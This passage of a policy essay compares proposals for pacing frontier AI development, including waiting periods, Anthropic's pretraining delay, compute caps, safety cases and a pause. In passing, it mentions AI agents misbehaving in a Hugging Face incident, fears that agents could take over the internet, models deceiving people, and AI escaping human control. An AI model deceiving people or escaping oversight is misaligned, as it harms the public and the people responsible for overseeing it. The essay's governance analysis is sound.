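The rule also needs a definition of "significantly greater". If it meant five points on a capability index, a company could improve its models three points at a time and never have to wait. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests a version that avoids this problem, in which companies could use a model only after a set period, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. This rule requires no forecast or measurement of capability, because a company knows when it trained each model. An auditor would still have to check that nobody was using a newer model on hidden computers. For this reason, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures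 as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even a waiting period needs audited records of how a company uses its computing power.

### The delay in pretraining

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), explains that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's parameters than it had at the time. He says no incident prompted the delay. The company will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

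Amodei considers six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on post-training anyway, which outsiders can't yet rule out.

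But a delay that barely slows progress can still be useful if the company uses the time. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That work preserves the company's options, since it can't take back stolen parameters. If the next model is unremarkable, Anthropic will have given up some of its lead but will keep the better security.

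### Unpredictable models or self-improving ones

These measures respond partly to unpredictability and partly to the fear that AI will improve itself too fast. If Anthropic could forecast exactly what each model would be able to do, a waiting period would still slow self-improvement, so most of the reason for it would remain. If forecasts stayed poor but AI was no help in AI research, the waiting period would have almost no purpose, because it restricts only the use of models in AI research. It would not make a model with an unforeseen talent for hacking any less dangerous to the public.

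The waiting period does guard against one kind of unpredictability, the pace of AI progress. Estimates of how much Anthropic has sped up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times its old rate, and nobody knows how fast AI could advance once it did most of the research. If every model has to wait 60 days before helping to build the next, the cycle can repeat at most six times a year, however fast the models work. At 90 days the limit is four times a year, and at Anthropic's 14 days it is 26, which is very loose. Amodei may have this kind of limit in mind when he calls the wait "a control rod", a phrase that Gould and Bostock quote.

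The pretraining delay would make sense in both imagined cases. Anthropic would need to protect a dangerous model's parameters whether or not it had foreseen the danger, and whether or not the model could do research. Unpredictability adds to the case for precaution here, because the company has to decide how much security it needs before it knows how valuable the model will be to a thief.

A company can follow a waiting period without predicting anything, but Amodei's wider case for slowing down relies on forecasts. He gave two reasons in September, the growing role of AI in AI research and the Hugging Face incident. The incident was a surprise, but the agents' behaviour worried him most. He feared that more capable agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

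### Building capacity and holding back on rules

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulation for now while building their ability to regulate competently later. It recommends starting early because institutions take a long time to build. A government that waits until the risks and benefits are obvious may not have time to hire experts, get access to information and write workable powers into law.

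Much like Sunstein, Winter and Bullock object that the precautionary principle gives little guidance about what to regulate. They recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, legal definitions that officials can update quickly, channels for sharing information with allies, security standards for model parameters, and the capacity to test models before release. They think the burden on companies would be negligible and taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

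This plan works well if no surprise comes, because the government has spent some money and restricted almost nobody. Its officials also keep learning and can later choose light or strict rules. If a surprise does come, a well-informed agency without the power to stop a release can only watch it, while an agency with broad emergency powers may use them badly or for political ends. The plan also assumes that the agency will have time to act. The clear signs before Mythos Preview came two months to a year ahead, which is enough time for an agency that already has its powers but probably not for a legislature that still has to grant them.

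Winter and Bullock expect both optimists and pessimists to support capacity-building. That is plausible for most of the items on their list, but one of their starting assumptions is that the benefits of transformative AI will likely outweigh its risks. A pessimist who rejects that assumption could want every item and still think the plan far too weak. Winter and Bullock also write that almost anything a government can do to improve the odds even marginally would be worth the cost. This argument is broader than they need, because a supporter of strict licensing could use it too.

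### Making developers prove safety

Bullock (2026) contrasts radical optionality with heavy restrictions that last until developers adequately prove their systems safe. In Westover's version, a company that wants to deploy a model presents a safety case showing that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If independent auditors find it unconvincing, the company stops development until it has answered their concerns. Amodei makes a related proposal to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026).

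Under this rule, unpredictability counts directly against the developer, because a company that can't say what its model might do will struggle to show that the model is safe. The rule therefore resembles the strong version of the argument for precaution. It could delay a harmless model indefinitely, because testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability. But it also produces useful information, since a company that has to write down its reasons for thinking a model is safe may find gaps in them.

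Westover's main objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on ad hoc judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and they would approve dangerous models. He also thinks that requiring safety cases could stop companies too late. Someone could steal a company's methods before it had built anything that needed a safety case, and a company that plans to stop just short of building a dangerous model may go too far. He acknowledges that the requirement could also stop companies for too long.

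Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, would be ideal if a government had time to prepare it. Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk per month, which adds up to about 11% over a year. Many people would consider that far too high. A much lower limit would be hard to enforce, though, because assessors cannot distinguish a monthly risk of 0.01% from one of 0.1% with current methods.

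### Limits on computing power for research

A government can also restrict the inputs to AI research, which doesn't require it to judge the resulting models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work, classify it by purpose and publish the totals for auditors to check. The companies would then reduce the share of computing used for research on new capabilities. In one example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%.

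They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. That is much longer than the delay modelled for a 60-day wait. They do not think a year would be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

A cap on research also answers Stein-Perlman's objection that methods accumulate while a limit on trained models is in force, because methods improve more slowly when companies have less computing power for experiments. If no surprising capabilities emerge, customers will have gained computing power, but everyone will have to wait longer for better models.

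Cheating is the main weakness of limits of this kind. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks they are easy to agree on and fairly easy to game. The same experiment can serve both safety and capabilities, and Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition to separate the two. Dean and Larsen believe stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total computing power, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%. Lifland and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem of definition by making companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research. A company would then have little reason to disguise valuable capability research as safety research, because its rivals could read it.

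In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Ideally, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more of its effect in the long run.

### A pause

The AI Futures Project wants to go further. Lifland argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. He thinks learning to align superintelligent AI with high confidence will take many years, longer than America's lead.

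Häggström thinks an AI company should stop even if none of its rivals do. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, near the Grand Canyon but with no idea where the edge is. In his view, slowing to 50 is not enough and the driver has to stop. This is close to a pure argument from unpredictability, except that the driver knows there is a canyon nearby. Someone in the same fog on an open plain would have much less reason to stop. Häggström's argument is therefore the weak version with a very high estimate of the danger. The comparison also leaves out competitors, but he argues elsewhere that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do.

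Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes companies can build it safely. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post supported Amodei's position with a calculation. If a company thinks the chance of a good outcome is about 80% when it leads and 60% when a rival does, then by its own estimate, stopping alone lowers that chance. But every company may believe this about itself, and the calculation doesn't count against a pause that binds all of them.

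In September, Amodei gave a different reason for rejecting the pause that the 2023 open letter demanded. He argues that the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about those risks from studying them. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This option-value reasoning makes a pause more attractive now than it was in 2023. He therefore has to rely on his claims about rivals, benefits and the possibility of building AI safely to reject one in 2026.

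His worry about rivals is also open to dispute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. That supports slower progress better than it supports a long halt, during which China could keep improving its methods. Leicht opposes a pause because he expects progress would later resume from a worse position. He prefers a speed that gives institutions time to catch up and can be adjusted as they do.

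If no surprise comes, a pause does far more harm than any of the other measures, because it delays every benefit of better models. Supporters would answer that a pause of several years is still worth accepting if the alternative is a substantial chance of extinction. The dispute then depends on how large that chance is, and knowing that capabilities are hard to forecast does little to settle it.

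### Where the three views can agree

The table gives the position that seems to fit each view best, though individual writers differ.

| Measure | Unpredictability is a reason for precaution | Forecasts are good enough to plan by | Ignorance gives policy no direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory, before release and internal use | More thorough where the forecast is close to danger | Acceptable if it helps defenders prepare |
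| Restricted release | The default for stronger models | For models that exceed their forecast | To give defenders early access |
| Embedded evaluators | Support | Support, as a source of data | Support, as a source of evidence |
| Waiting period | Support, probably a longer one | Length set by measured progress | Only with evidence that self-improvement is a danger |
| Building state capacity | Support, but not enough alone | Support | Strong support |
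| Safety cases | Support | Support if good forecasts count as proof | Oppose as a condition for training |
| Cap on research computing | Support | Adjust it as capabilities change | Mostly oppose |
| Pause | Support if the danger seems high enough | Only if forecasts point to danger | Oppose |

Evaluators and state capacity attract the widest support because they produce information and restrict very few people. Liability doesn't require a forecast either, since courts judge harm after it has happened. Amodei wants companies that fail to take reasonable care to remain liable for the harm they cause, even if they have complied with AI laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. Liability suits people who object to restricting those who have done nothing wrong, but no company could compensate the victims of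 a large enough catastrophe.

People can also support the same measure for opposite reasons. Leicht points out that someone who dislikes safety regulation may still favour slower progress, because it gives defenders time and makes a drastic government crackdown less likely. Amodei and Lifland disagree about a pause but both support risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period.

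People who agree that a model should be tested may still disagree about what to do when the result is unclear. Suppose a company tests a model for three weeks and finds nothing dangerous, but the model's score on hacking tasks was still rising when the testers ran out of money. Someone who treats unpredictability as a reason for precaution would withhold the model until the score levelled off. A forecaster would compare the score with the prediction and release the model if the two matched and the safety margin was intact. Someone who thinks ignorance is no reason either to release a model or to withhold it would ask whoever wants to withhold this one to justify doing so, and might give cybersecurity defenders access first.

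A law has to establish whether a model is released or withheld by default, if only by setting what happens when the deadline for a decision passes. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking models, but officials could follow such a process under either default.
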